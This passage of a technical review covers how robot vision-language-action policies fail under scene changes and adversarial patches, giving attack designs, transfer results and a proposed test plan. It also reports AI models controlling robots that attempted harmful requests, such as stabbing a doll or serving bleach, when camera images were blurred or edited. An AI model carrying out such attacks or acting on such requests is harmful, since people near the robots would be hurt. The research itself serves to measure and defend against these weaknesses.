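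Implicit bias and superposition imply different effects of widening a layer. The cluster proofs hold at any network width, but in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the attacks disappeared once the layer had a dimension for every class. OpenVLA chooses among only 256 levels for each number in an action. Llama 3 8B, a language model about the same size as the one inside OpenVLA, represents text in 4,096 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to force the action levels to overlap. If superposition makes such a policy fragile, the overlap is probably in earlier layers, among visual features that nobody has yet listed.

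## The view that ordinary change in the scene is the larger problem

The explanations so far concern changes that someone designs, but robots also face ordinary ones, such as when someone bumps the camera, the sun goes down, or a new cereal box replaces the old one. On one view, these distribution shifts cause most robot failures, and an attack is only the worst shift that someone could find.

The argument is partly about frequency. Suppose the scene has changed noticeably in one working session out of five, and the change lowers the robot's success rate by 20 percentage points. That adds four failures per 100 sessions. An attack that always worked would have to hit four sessions in 100 to cause as many, and most kitchens and warehouses probably don't have attackers that persistent. But an attacker can choose when the robot fails, and dropping a bottle is less serious than failing while holding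 a knife, so a count of failures can't settle which problem matters more.

### How a policy leaves its training data

A policy that learns by imitation also creates distribution shift through its own mistakes, because a wrong movement can take the arm into situations that a skilled operator rarely encounters. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much these compounding errors can reduce performance.

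Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability $p$ in situations like those in the demonstrations, and a task takes $T$ steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of wrong actions would be $pT$. With $p = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 0.1.

Now suppose that mistakes spread. Until the first one, the robot has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations and the error rate $p$ still applies. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $p$. In the worst case, the policy is lost from then on and every remaining action is wrong, which makes $T-t+1$ wrong actions. Adding up the possibilities gives

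$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong actions}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; p\,T^2$$

The bound on the right is $0.001\times 100^2=10$, or 100 times the earlier figure. The sum in the middle is about 5; the bound is larger because it counts every remaining stretch as the full $T$. Doubling the task's length doubles the earlier figure but quadruples the bound.

Even in this worst case, about 90% of attempts contain no mistakes, while the rest go wrong on about half of their steps on average. A policy that recovers from small mistakes will do much better than this bound. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes and gradually handing control from the expert to the policy, so that the training data include situations the policy itself causes. They tested this on a racing game and *Mario Bros.* A later method, DAgger, asks the expert what to do in the situations the policy has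 reached, which is laborious when the expert is a person steering a robot arm.

### Small errors in continuous movements

The calculation treats each action as right or wrong. This suits a chess move, but a gripper's movement almost never matches the expert's exactly, so it matters whether a deviation of a millimetre shrinks or grows. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such a deviation can grow exponentially even when the robot would return to its path if left alone.

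A simplified example shows how. Let $x_t$ be the gripper's distance from its path and $u_t$ the policy's correction:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + b\,u_t$$

With no correction, the distance halves at every step. The number $b$ is $+1$ on one robot and $-1$ on another, so the same command moves their grippers in opposite directions. An expert on the first robot uses $u_t=-0.8\,x_t$, which moves the gripper to the other side of the path, at 0.3 times its previous distance. On the second robot the same rule multiplies the distance by 1.3, so a deviation of one millimetre grows to about 19 centimetres after 20 steps. If every demonstration stays exactly on the path, $x_t$ is always zero and no one can tell from the recordings which robot the policy will control.

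In this example, a policy could stay safe by never correcting. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by constructing problems in which a policy that does nothing fails to match the demonstrations. For a family of such problems, any smooth policy without randomness makes errors in use that exceed the errors possible on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Neither adding the same random noise in every situation nor collecting more demonstrations of the same kind removes this gap.

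The theorem concerns the worst case, but it also suggests ways to avoid it. One is action chunking, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. Another is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. On the hardest system constructed for the paper, ordinary imitation drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Sending no commands still worked better in the end than any learned policy.

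Demonstrations that spread out around the path also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording can be enough to limit compounding error, because the data then include recoveries without further input from the expert. Compounding error is a real risk for imitation, but developers can reduce it without a new theory of vision. With chunking, however, a policy can't respond to a moved object until the chunk ends.

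### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the demonstrations by relying on a cue that stops being reliable when the robot acts. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in a 2019 paper. In their example, a policy learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light coming on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead.

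In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each time. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame is wrong only when braking starts or stops, in about 20 frames, so it is 98% accurate on the recording. When the policy drives the car, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the car never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect by printing the player's previous action on the screen of Atari games. The imitating policies played worse even though they had more information. To fix this, the researchers trained a policy that could work with different subsets of the inputs, then used a few trials or questions to an expert to find the subset that causes the expert's actions. More recordings of the same driver don't help, because the light predicts braking just as well in those.

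Like the dashboard light, the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs predict the right answer in the training data. But an attacker has to alter a fragile pattern to cause an error, whereas the dashboard light misleads the policy as soon as the policy takes over.

Large collections of robot data make other shortcuts possible. Youguang Xing and others examined them in a 2025 paper on shortcut learning in generalist robot policies. Collections such as Open X-Embodiment, the source of OpenVLA's demonstrations, combine recordings from many laboratories. Recordings from one laboratory vary little but differ greatly from those of the others. A policy can then identify the task from the camera angle or the table instead of the instruction. Adding another laboratory with one table and one camera makes the collection larger but doesn't remove the link between scene and task.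 The researchers found that altering the existing recordings to mix backgrounds and viewpoints across tasks reduced the problem.

### What changes of scene cost

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the task success rates of ten policies fell when one part of a simulated scene changed. The table gives the drops in percentage points. Without any change, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of trials, its later version OpenVLA-OFT in 97.1%, and π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, in 94.2%.

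| What changed | Average drop, ten policies | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 75 | 37 | 78 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 72 | 60 | 88 |
| Image noise or blur | 40 | 57 | 20 | 15 |
| Object layout | 30 | 45 | 20 | 24 |
| Lighting | 30 | 72 | 11 | 15 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 50 | 16 | 33 |
| Background textures | 23 | 51 | 5 | 16 |

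Some of these changes are larger than a bumped tripod would cause. The camera could move to twice its original distance or swing 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. But changing the arm's starting pose, which alters very little of what the task requires, reduced performance almost as much as moving the camera.

A second camera on the wrist makes a policy much less sensitive to changes in the main camera's view. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points when the main camera moved, but a version without the wrist camera lost 79. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's picture with black frames, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. Much of their apparent resistance to poor lighting therefore comes from the wrist camera.

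In repeated trials with OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes also consistently left fewer successes than would be expected if each change removed the same share of successes regardless of the other. For example, if a policy succeeded in 90% of trials normally and 60% after either change, the expected rate after both would be $0.6\times0.6/0.9=40\%$. Several things usually change at once in a real room, so the table may understate how far success rates fall there.

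Newer policies do better, though they improve on different changes. In the official LIBERO-Plus test, a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and then attempts each changed task once (*DIVA*, 2026). *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy with a success rate of 98.2% in the original scenes and 96.2% with a changed starting pose, where most of the 2025 policies had failed, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses movements relative to what it sees, instead of in fixed room coordinates. It did better than the first policy with a moved camera (69.7%) and a changed layout (82.1%) but much worse with a changed starting pose (66.0%).

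*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the sharpest contrast between types of scene change. Its policy's success rate fell by 1.6 points with changes in lighting, 1.1 with changes in background and 0.5 with image noise, but by 78.8 points with camera changes, to 9.8%. A team that tested only lighting and image noise would have thought the policy very robust.

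RoboTwin-Plus, a benchmark in *HOG-WAM* (2026), adds corrupted camera images to a different set of simulated tasks. On one task, emptying a bin into a larger one, a policy called FastWAM succeeded 96 times out of 100 in the normal scene and 94 times in randomised scenes. With mild noise in the images, typically about ten brightness steps out of 255, it succeeded only 42 times. The same noise had no effect on FastWAM in another task, adjusting a bottle.

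Physical tests suggest that moving a camera need not be disastrous. *SGMR* (2026) turned the main camera of a small real arm by up to 60 degrees to either side after recording 150 ordinary demonstrations. One policy succeeded in 74 of 90 trials and another in 66. These results don't contradict the simulations, because the arm also had a wrist camera and there were only three tasks. But they are a reason not to apply the simulations' percentages directly to a real robot.

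### Instructions that a policy ignores

The small average drop for wording is poor evidence that a policy follows its instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it succeeded about as often as before on the Object suite, and success fell sharply only on the long tasks. When they kept the scene but asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went on with the original task. The policy had learned which movement goes with which scene, so rewording the instruction had little effect.

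Zhou and colleagues' tests with LIBERO-PRO showed the same habit. π0.5 almost never succeeded there when the instruction named another task in the same scene. It scores 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, where the instruction still names the practised task, so a single robustness score would hide the difference.

More varied training data can help a great deal. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations with changed scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The training scenes came from the same software as the test scenes, so the result shows that a team can train for a change it expects, but is much weaker evidence about changes the team didn't think of.

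### Blurred cameras and dangerous requests

The failures described so far were unfinished tasks. In November 2026, Robocurve published RoboSpoof, a set of tests in which failure meant attempting a dangerous task. Robocurve is a public benefit corporation that evaluates robots and AI, according to its launch page at the start-up investor Y Combinator. The tests put five general-purpose models in control of a real robot with two arms and three cameras. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the set-up and results.

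The robot received five requests that it should have refused, such as stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster, and making someone a drink from a bottle of bleach. The researchers tested each model with clear images, blurred images, and images edited to make the scene look harmless. The edited images showed an apple in place of the doll and a soft-drink label on the bleach, but the real objects stayed where they were.

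| Images | Trials with an attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Edited to look harmless | 291 of 300 | 97% |

Blurring the images caused almost as many failures as deliberately editing them to deceive the models, although the blur added no false information. Four of the five models attempted 97% to 100% of the requests with blurred images. Google's Gemini 4 Argon attempted only 45%, so the failure isn't inevitable, but it attempted 85% with edited images.

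The last row shows little about weaknesses in neural networks, because a person who saw only an apple would also cut it. With blurred images, by contrast, the models could no longer tell what lay under the knife and could have stopped, but they attempted the stabbing in 85% of trials. Better object recognition would not completely remove this failure to respond to uncertainty.

The percentages count attempts, not injuries. The containers were empty, the socket had no power, another model judged each attempt, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. The rate with clear images also depends strongly on the choice of models and tasks. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reported a far higher rate from an earlier Robocurve test with some different models and tasks. Comparing the results for clear and blurred images is more informative than either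 rate alone, because the models and requests were the same.

Moving a model from answering written questions to controlling a robot can itself make it behave worse. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) concludes that refusals in text don't carry over to robot control. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the results aren't estimates of how often a household robot would fail this way.

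### Two recalls on the road

Driverless cars provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after an empty one hit a car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the software had wrongly predicted the movement of a car that approached slowly from a side driveway and then stopped. That month Waymo also recalled 1,212 vehicles because an earlier version of its software could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers.

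No attacker took part in either case. A hesitant driver and a chain across a car park entrance are unusual enough to be rare in training data, but a large fleet will still encounter them. The recall reports don't establish that missing data caused the errors, which could also have come from the large amount of hand-written code in a driverless car. The cases show that ordinary road scenes can make these systems fail, but not that distribution shift is the main cause of their failures.

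### Whether shift and attack are one failure

Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and others made the best case for treating the two as one problem in a 2019 paper on errors in noise. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise in each value has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the decision boundary near the image is flat, its distance from the clean image is

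$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with $\Phi^{-1}$ as in the two-spheres limit. For an image with 150,528 values, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is only 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 39$ away, or about 167 times as far. Spread evenly over the image, the shortest harmful change is about a sixth of one brightness step per value. Even an error rate of one in a billion would put the boundary only 0.6 away.

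Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of real image classifiers were about as close as this formula predicts. On this account, an attack finds the closest point of a region that random noise already sometimes enters.

If this account is right, training against one kind of change should help with the other, and to some extent it does. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers better at handling noise and blur, and that training with noise gave some protection against small attacks. But both kinds of training made the classifiers worse on images with fog or low contrast. Fog changes an image smoothly over large areas, and a model that has learned to ignore fine detail may depend more on the coarse features that fog removes. Training with noise also gives only limited protection against attacks, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with networks trained on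 noisy digits.

The account fits robots even less well. Moving a camera can change most pixel values by far more than 8/255, well beyond the limit of an ordinary attack, and a formula about random noise around one image can't predict the effect. The policy that lost half a point to image noise lost almost 79 points when the camera moved, which suggests that even failures under unplanned changes don't share one cause. And if a policy ignores the name of the object in its instruction, moving the decision boundary farther from the image wouldn't fix that.

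So the claim holds fairly well for faint pixel changes and random noise, but not for distribution shift in general. A robot's developers can't use success against one as evidence about the other.

### Shift as a tool for an attacker

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses without designing an adversarial pattern. They could dirty the lens, move a lamp, turn the camera or put the target somewhere unusual. None of this requires the model's parameters or access to its image feed, and a dirty lens looks like an accident afterwards. Published benchmarks already show which kinds of change degrade the performance of which policies.

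An attacker who relies on ordinary changes in the scene gives up control over what the robot does. A moved camera may make the arm miss the bottle, but it is unlikely to make the arm pick up a particular knife. The RoboSpoof results are an important exception, because the harmful action comes from the instruction and the blur only hides the reason to refuse it. A person who can both give the robot orders and smear its camera may get the action they asked for. A failure monitor that stops the arm when the view is poor could help here, whether or not the blur was deliberate.

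The overlap also affects how to interpret studies of patch attacks. A bright printed square on the table is a new object in the scene, and a policy that fails when the layout changes may fail because of the square, whatever is printed on it. Unless a random pattern of the same size does much less harm, the study shows little more than that an attacker could disrupt the policy with an ordinary object, such as a place mat.

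## Whether robot policies inherit the weaknesses of their pretrained models

Attackers usually can't obtain the weights of a company's robot policy. But most VLAs are fine-tuned from vision-language models that anyone can download. If the original model's weaknesses survive fine-tuning, an attacker could design a patch using that model and use it against a robot policy they have never run. In 2026 tests, one kind of patch cut OpenVLA's success rate by more than half but made almost no difference to π0.5.

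### What fine-tuning leaves in place

OpenVLA starts from the weights of a model called Prismatic-7B and is fine-tuned to output movements instead of text. The two models have the same design. Prismatic-7B's connecting network passes the language model 256 lists of numbers, called visual tokens, one for each square of a 16-by-16 grid.

The robot data are far smaller and narrower than the collection of pictures and text on which the ancestor trained. A single linear layer shows why this could leave much of the ancestor's behaviour in place. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Each step of gradient descent on a training input $x_i$ adds a term $e_i x_i^{\top}$ to $W$, where $e_i$ depends on the error and the step size. After fine-tuning, the layer's response to a pattern $\delta$ has therefore changed by

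$$\Delta W\,\delta=\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^{\top}\delta)$$

If the pattern is at right angles to every robot frame, each $x_i^{\top}\delta$ is zero and the layer responds to the pattern exactly as it did before training on those frames. Training on kitchen tables, for example, changes the response to kitchen tables and similar scenes. Real networks have many layers, and a patch overlaps somewhat with ordinary pictures, so this argument gives a reason to expect robot policies to inherit the weakness but does not prove that they do. It also suggests that more varied robot data would change more of the pretrained model's behaviour.

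### The first patches, and three ways they can do harm

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of patches against VLAs in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacks were white-box, using OpenVLA's weights. Some patches pushed the predicted movement as far as possible from the correct one, and others steered it towards a movement the attacker chose. The errors had to be large because a shift to the next of OpenVLA's 256 action levels barely changes the arm's movement. With the patches in view, failure rates reached 100% in simulation and 43% on a physical robot.

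A patch can make a robot fail by blocking its view of something it needs, by looking unfamiliar, or by having a pattern that exploits the model's weights. Only the last effect comes from adversarial design. To separate the effects, researchers compare the adversarial patch with two control patches of the same size. A plain grey patch mostly blocks the view, while a patch of random noise also looks unfamiliar. If the adversarial patch causes more failures than either control, the extra failures are evidence of adversarial design.

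Random noise is an imperfect control, because what a patch depicts can also matter. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. The policy failed 16% of the time with no patch, 27% with a patch of random noise, and 66% with an unoptimised picture of a robot arm. The paper argues that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a second arm misleads it. The same picture did little harm to two other policies, UniVLA and CronusVLA.

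Fu and colleagues also tested how well white-box patches transfer between models. An earlier type of patch, designed on the Spatial version of OpenVLA, caused failure rates of at least 92% on all four versions of OpenVLA. The failure rate was only 18% on UniVLA, compared with 7% for random noise, and 13% on CronusVLA, compared with 10% for noise. Fu and colleagues' own patch, designed to look like a robot arm, raised the failure rate to 74% on UniVLA but only 21% on CronusVLA. It may have transferred better to UniVLA because UniVLA and OpenVLA share an ancestor model. But because the patch was designed on a robot policy, the shared weakness could also have arisen during robot training.

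### Patches designed on the ancestor alone

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, removed this ambiguity by designing patches without any robot policy. Their strongest patches disturbed the visual tokens of the ancestor vision-language model, weakening the evidence for the objects and positions mentioned in the instruction. Each patch covered 5% of the image, at a random position that stayed fixed during an episode. The team tested OpenVLA and UniVLA with patches designed on Prismatic-7B, and π0.5 with patches designed on its ancestor, PaliGemma-3B, using one patch for each of the robot's two cameras.

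The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, with 500 episodes per suite.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% | 96.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% | 94.6% |
| Designed on the ancestor | 33.2% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

OpenVLA lost about 36 percentage points in all. It lost 21 to a plain grey patch, random noise was no worse than grey, and adversarial design added about 16 to the loss. UniVLA lost 19 points to the grey patch, another 7 when the patch was random noise, and another 22 when it was adversarially designed. Both policies therefore inherited a weakness, but the grey patch accounted for more than half of OpenVLA's loss. On π0.5, the designed patch reduced performance by one point more than random noise did, a difference that could easily arise by chance in 2,000 episodes.

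The controls vary a good deal between studies. Random noise over 5% of the image lowered UniVLA's score by 26 points in the tests by Pang and colleagues but by only 2 in those by Fu and colleagues. The gap might arise because a patch at a random position can cover the target object, or because Pang and colleagues ran one UniVLA model on all four suites while Fu and colleagues ran a separate model for each. A designed patch from one study therefore can't be compared fairly with a random patch from another.

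The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from patches designed on the wrong model. Pang and colleagues designed patches in the same way on three vision-language models and tried all of them on OpenVLA:

| Model used to design the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | direct ancestor | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | language model, but not the vision encoders | 43.78% |
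| PaliGemma-3B | neither the language model nor the paired vision encoders | 48.73% |
| None (random noise) | nothing | 48.98% |

The PaliGemma patches are a better control for unfamiliar appearance than random noise, because they were designed the same way as the other patches. They did no more harm than noise, so a patch has to be designed for a model that OpenVLA descends from to do extra damage. This ordering fits the superposition account, in which attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly, but it also fits any other account in which related models stay similar. The three models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show which shared part matters most.

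An attacker can design effective patches without pictures of the target's tasks. Patches designed with real photographs from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot recordings, reduced OpenVLA's success rate in the simulator to 32.9%, almost the same rate as with patches designed from simulated frames.

Pang and colleagues also report that the patches work best on tasks that require locating objects precisely, but most of the apparent difference between the Spatial and Long suites comes from their different success rates under random noise. The designed patch lowered success by 27 percentage points more than random noise did on Spatial, and by only 8 points more on Long. However, random noise had already cut success on Long to 21.5%, which left little room for a further drop. Of the successes that remained under random noise, the designed patch eliminated 41% on Spatial and 39% on Long.

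On the Spatial suite, the designed patch moved OpenVLA's individual predicted actions only about 12% farther from their usual values than random noise did, but its success rate fell from 66.2% to 39.0%, perhaps because the errors compounded over an episode.

### Two untested reasons for π0.5's resistance

Pang and colleagues give two reasons why their patches failed on π0.5. The first is that training changed a large fraction of PaliGemma's 3 billion parameters, so π0.5's internal representation no longer matches PaliGemma's. The second is that π0.5 produces movements through many small denoising steps, which could smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the arm. They didn't test either reason separately. π0.5 differs from OpenVLA in both respects, and also has a second camera and different training data.

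The second reason is doubtful even in principle. π0.5 uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them towards a sequence of actions in ten steps:

$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau}=A^{\tau}+\Delta\tau\;v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)$$

Here $A^{\tau}$ is the unfinished action, $v_\theta$ is the direction the network moves it, and $o$ is what the robot observes, including the camera images. The process removes noise from the action but doesn't change the image, so the patch influences all ten steps. Suppose the patch shifts $v_\theta$ by the same error $e$ each time. Each step has size $1/10$, so the final action is wrong by $10\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times e=e$. The process would smooth out this error only if later steps corrected the errors of earlier ones while the patch was still in view.

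In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) measured what happens to such errors in π0, which also uses flow matching. They showed the network a patched image at one step and clean images at all the others. An error introduced early first shrank but then grew about threefold. Errors introduced in the last few steps rarely made the robot fail. So some smoothing occurs, but it doesn't reliably protect the policy.

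### What happens when the attacker has π0.5's weights

Tae and Lee also ran the white-box test that the ancestor study lacks. They used π0.5's weights and frames from only the Spatial suite to design a patch, then pasted it over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. π0.5's average success rate over all four suites fell from 97.3% to below 1%. A random patch of the same size lowered it only to about 91%, so nearly all of the drop came from the patch's adversarial design.

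The failures also appear to come from the patch's design rather than from a blocked view. In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined with π0, the robot closed its gripper at around control step 46 without the patch. With the patch, it closed the gripper within the first seven steps, long before it was near an object. The arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the target averaged about 18 centimetres.

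Some of π0.5's resistance seems real. Tae and Lee needed a patch covering about 8% of the wrist image to attack π0.5, but only about 2% to attack π0. Patches also transferred poorly from π0 to π0.5. A patch designed on π0 removed 8.9% of π0.5's successes, hardly more than the 6.5% that random noise removed, while a patch designed on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's successes. π0.5 is therefore harder to attack than π0, especially without access to its weights, but it isn't immune.

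Weaker white-box attacks also failed, so one failed attack proves little. An attack on the visual features alone removed only 1.5% of π0.5's successes. If Tae and Lee computed it with π0.5's own weights, as their white-box setting implies, a mismatch with PaliGemma can't explain this failure. The attack itself may be poor, since a version that Pang and colleagues adapted to Prismatic-7B barely did better than random noise on OpenVLA.

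Another attack, aimed at the finished action, had widely varying results. Over three attempts on the Spatial suite, it eliminated an average of 34.7% of the policy's successes, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. One attempt that worked completely and two that almost entirely failed would produce those figures. A team that made only one attempt could easily have concluded that π0.5 was robust.

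Other flow-matching policies are vulnerable when the attacker has the weights. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed a different task that the attacker had chosen. This measure separates the effect of a patch's design from the other two effects well, because a blocked view might make a robot drop the milk but would hardly ever make it put the cream cheese in the basket. Random patches never redirected any of the five policies tested on LIBERO. Designed patches redirected a flow-matching policy called PI in about 70% of trials and another, GR00T, in about 51%.

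When the attack made faint changes to the whole image instead of adding a patch, within a budget of 8/255, the success rates were 89% for PI and 96% for GR00T. The rate was 57% for FAST, which outputs its actions as tokens, as OpenVLA does. If flow matching gave strong protection, FAST should have had the highest rate. But Ye and colleagues designed a separate change for each policy and each pair of tasks, so these results don't show that such attacks transfer. Patches they moved between two versions of another policy, InstructVLA, succeeded at most 12% of the time.

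A policy that resists patches may still be vulnerable to attacks through other inputs. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) redirected robots by slightly rewording the instruction, with success rates above 90% on seven of nine VLA designs.

### A patch that crossed between policies

In November 2026, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, reported much stronger transfer. They designed a patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. In the simulator, they placed the patch on the table as a square 25 centimetres wide, under the object that the robot had to pick up. The simulator then rendered it in perspective for each camera, with the arm and other objects hiding parts of it. They tested the same patch on four other policies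 without changing it:

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Patch designed on FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

The random patch lowered π0's success rate by 17 points, and the adversarial patch lowered it by another 52. On FastWAM, the policy Liu and colleagues used to design the adversarial patch, the additional drop was only 27 points. A second patch, designed with a different measure of disturbance, gave similar results, including a 26% success rate on π0. Flow matching evidently didn't protect π0 from these transferred patches, so it alone can't explain π0.5's resistance. Liu and colleagues did not test π0.5.

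In tasks with two objects, the five policies completed only 10 of 300 episodes when the patch lay under the second object. In 87% of the failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly, so the patch disrupted one part of the task and left the rest largely intact. This test did not include a random patch for comparison, but with four other designed patches, the policies completed between 33 and 142 episodes.

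### Why the studies disagree

The three main experiments on this family of policies differ in almost every respect except the benchmark:

| | Pang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Tae and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy attacked | π0.5 | π0 | π0.5 |
| Attacker's access | ancestor model | a different robot policy | the policy itself |
| Position | random, in both camera images | under the target object | over the gripper |
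| Size | 5% of each image | 25 cm square in the scene | about 8% of the wrist image |
| How the patch entered the image | pasted on | rendered in the scene | pasted on |
| Success with no patch | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| Success with a random patch | 94.6% | 76.25% | about 91% |
| Success with the designed patch | 93.6% | 24.25% | below 1% |

A patch's position strongly affects how well it works. π0 succeeded in 24% of trials when Liu and colleagues put a designed patch under the target, but in 50% to 77% when they put the same patch at three fixed places on the table. Pang and colleagues placed their patches at random, which probably made them weaker. But poor placement can't be the whole explanation, because randomly placed patches still did considerable harm to OpenVLA and UniVLA.

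A patch's effect also depends on which model the attacker uses to design it. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using only a public vision encoder that several world action models reuse. The patch, pasted into a corner of the camera image, reduced FastWAM's success rate on LIBERO from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch left it at 81.45%. The same patch left two versions of DreamWAM, another such model, with success rates of 1.45% and 1%. This is the clearest case of inheritance because the attacker designs the patch on the same encoder that the robot uses.

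Lu and colleagues also traced how a small patch could have such a wide effect. As the image passed through one layer of the encoder, the share of the disturbance outside the patch rose from under 1% to about 71%. With random noise, that share stayed under 1%. Unlike blocking one corner of the view, the designed pattern altered the encoder's description of the whole scene.

Liu and colleagues then adapted this method to their own test, placing the patch under the target object. FastWAM succeeded in 41.5% of trials with the adapted patch, compared with 62.25% with a random patch. A patch is evidently much more effective when it always occupies the same pixels than when the camera sees it from changing angles and objects partly hide it. π0, which has a different vision encoder, succeeded in 74.5% of trials with the adapted patch, barely below the 76.25% with random noise.

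In that comparison, all the patches had the same size and position and were tested in the same simulator. The patch designed on FastWAM's vision encoder hardly transferred to π0, while the patch designed on the part of FastWAM that produces actions transferred very well. Liu and colleagues adapted the rival method themselves, so it may not have performed as well as it could. Still, the result suggests that patches aimed at a vision encoder mostly affect policies with the same or a closely related encoder. It also suggests that robot policies share other weaknesses that don't come from a shared pretrained model.

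One of Pang and colleagues' own results supports this. A patch they designed on OpenVLA reduced π0.5's success rate to 82.9%, about 12 points lower than random noise did, even though the two policies were built on different pretrained models. That patch did more harm than any patch designed on π0.5's own pretrained model. Robot policies train on similar arms and similar tasks, which may give them weaknesses that vision-language models don't have. The success of patches that resemble a robot arm is consistent with this, but nobody has yet identified what the policies share.

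### Experiments that would settle it

To separate Pang and colleagues' two reasons for the resistance, changed representations and a different action method, a team could train four policies from one ancestor on the same demonstrations. Two would keep the ancestor's vision weights frozen and two would let them change. In each pair, one policy would output tokens and the other would use flow matching. The team would then test all four against the same patch, designed on the ancestor. Changed representations would explain the resistance if the patch worked only on the policies with frozen weights, and the action method would explain it if the patch worked only on those that output tokens.

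Testing whether newer policies are robust requires comparing attackers with different levels of access under the same conditions. For π0.5, one attacker could have access to PaliGemma, another to a different robot policy, a third to π0.5's vision encoder, and a fourth to all of π0.5's weights. Each would design patches of several sizes, which would be rendered in the scene at the same position. The controls would be a grey patch, a patch of random noise, and a copy of each designed patch cut into pieces and rearranged, which keeps its colours but destroys most of the design.

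An attacker who has a robust policy's weights would still need a very large patch to make it fail, whereas a policy that resists only transferred attacks would fail against a small patch made with its own weights but withstand patches made on other models. The white-box results suggest that π0.5 is closer to the second case, although it needed a patch with four times the area that π0 did. The simplest missing test is to run Liu and colleagues' existing patch on π0.5.

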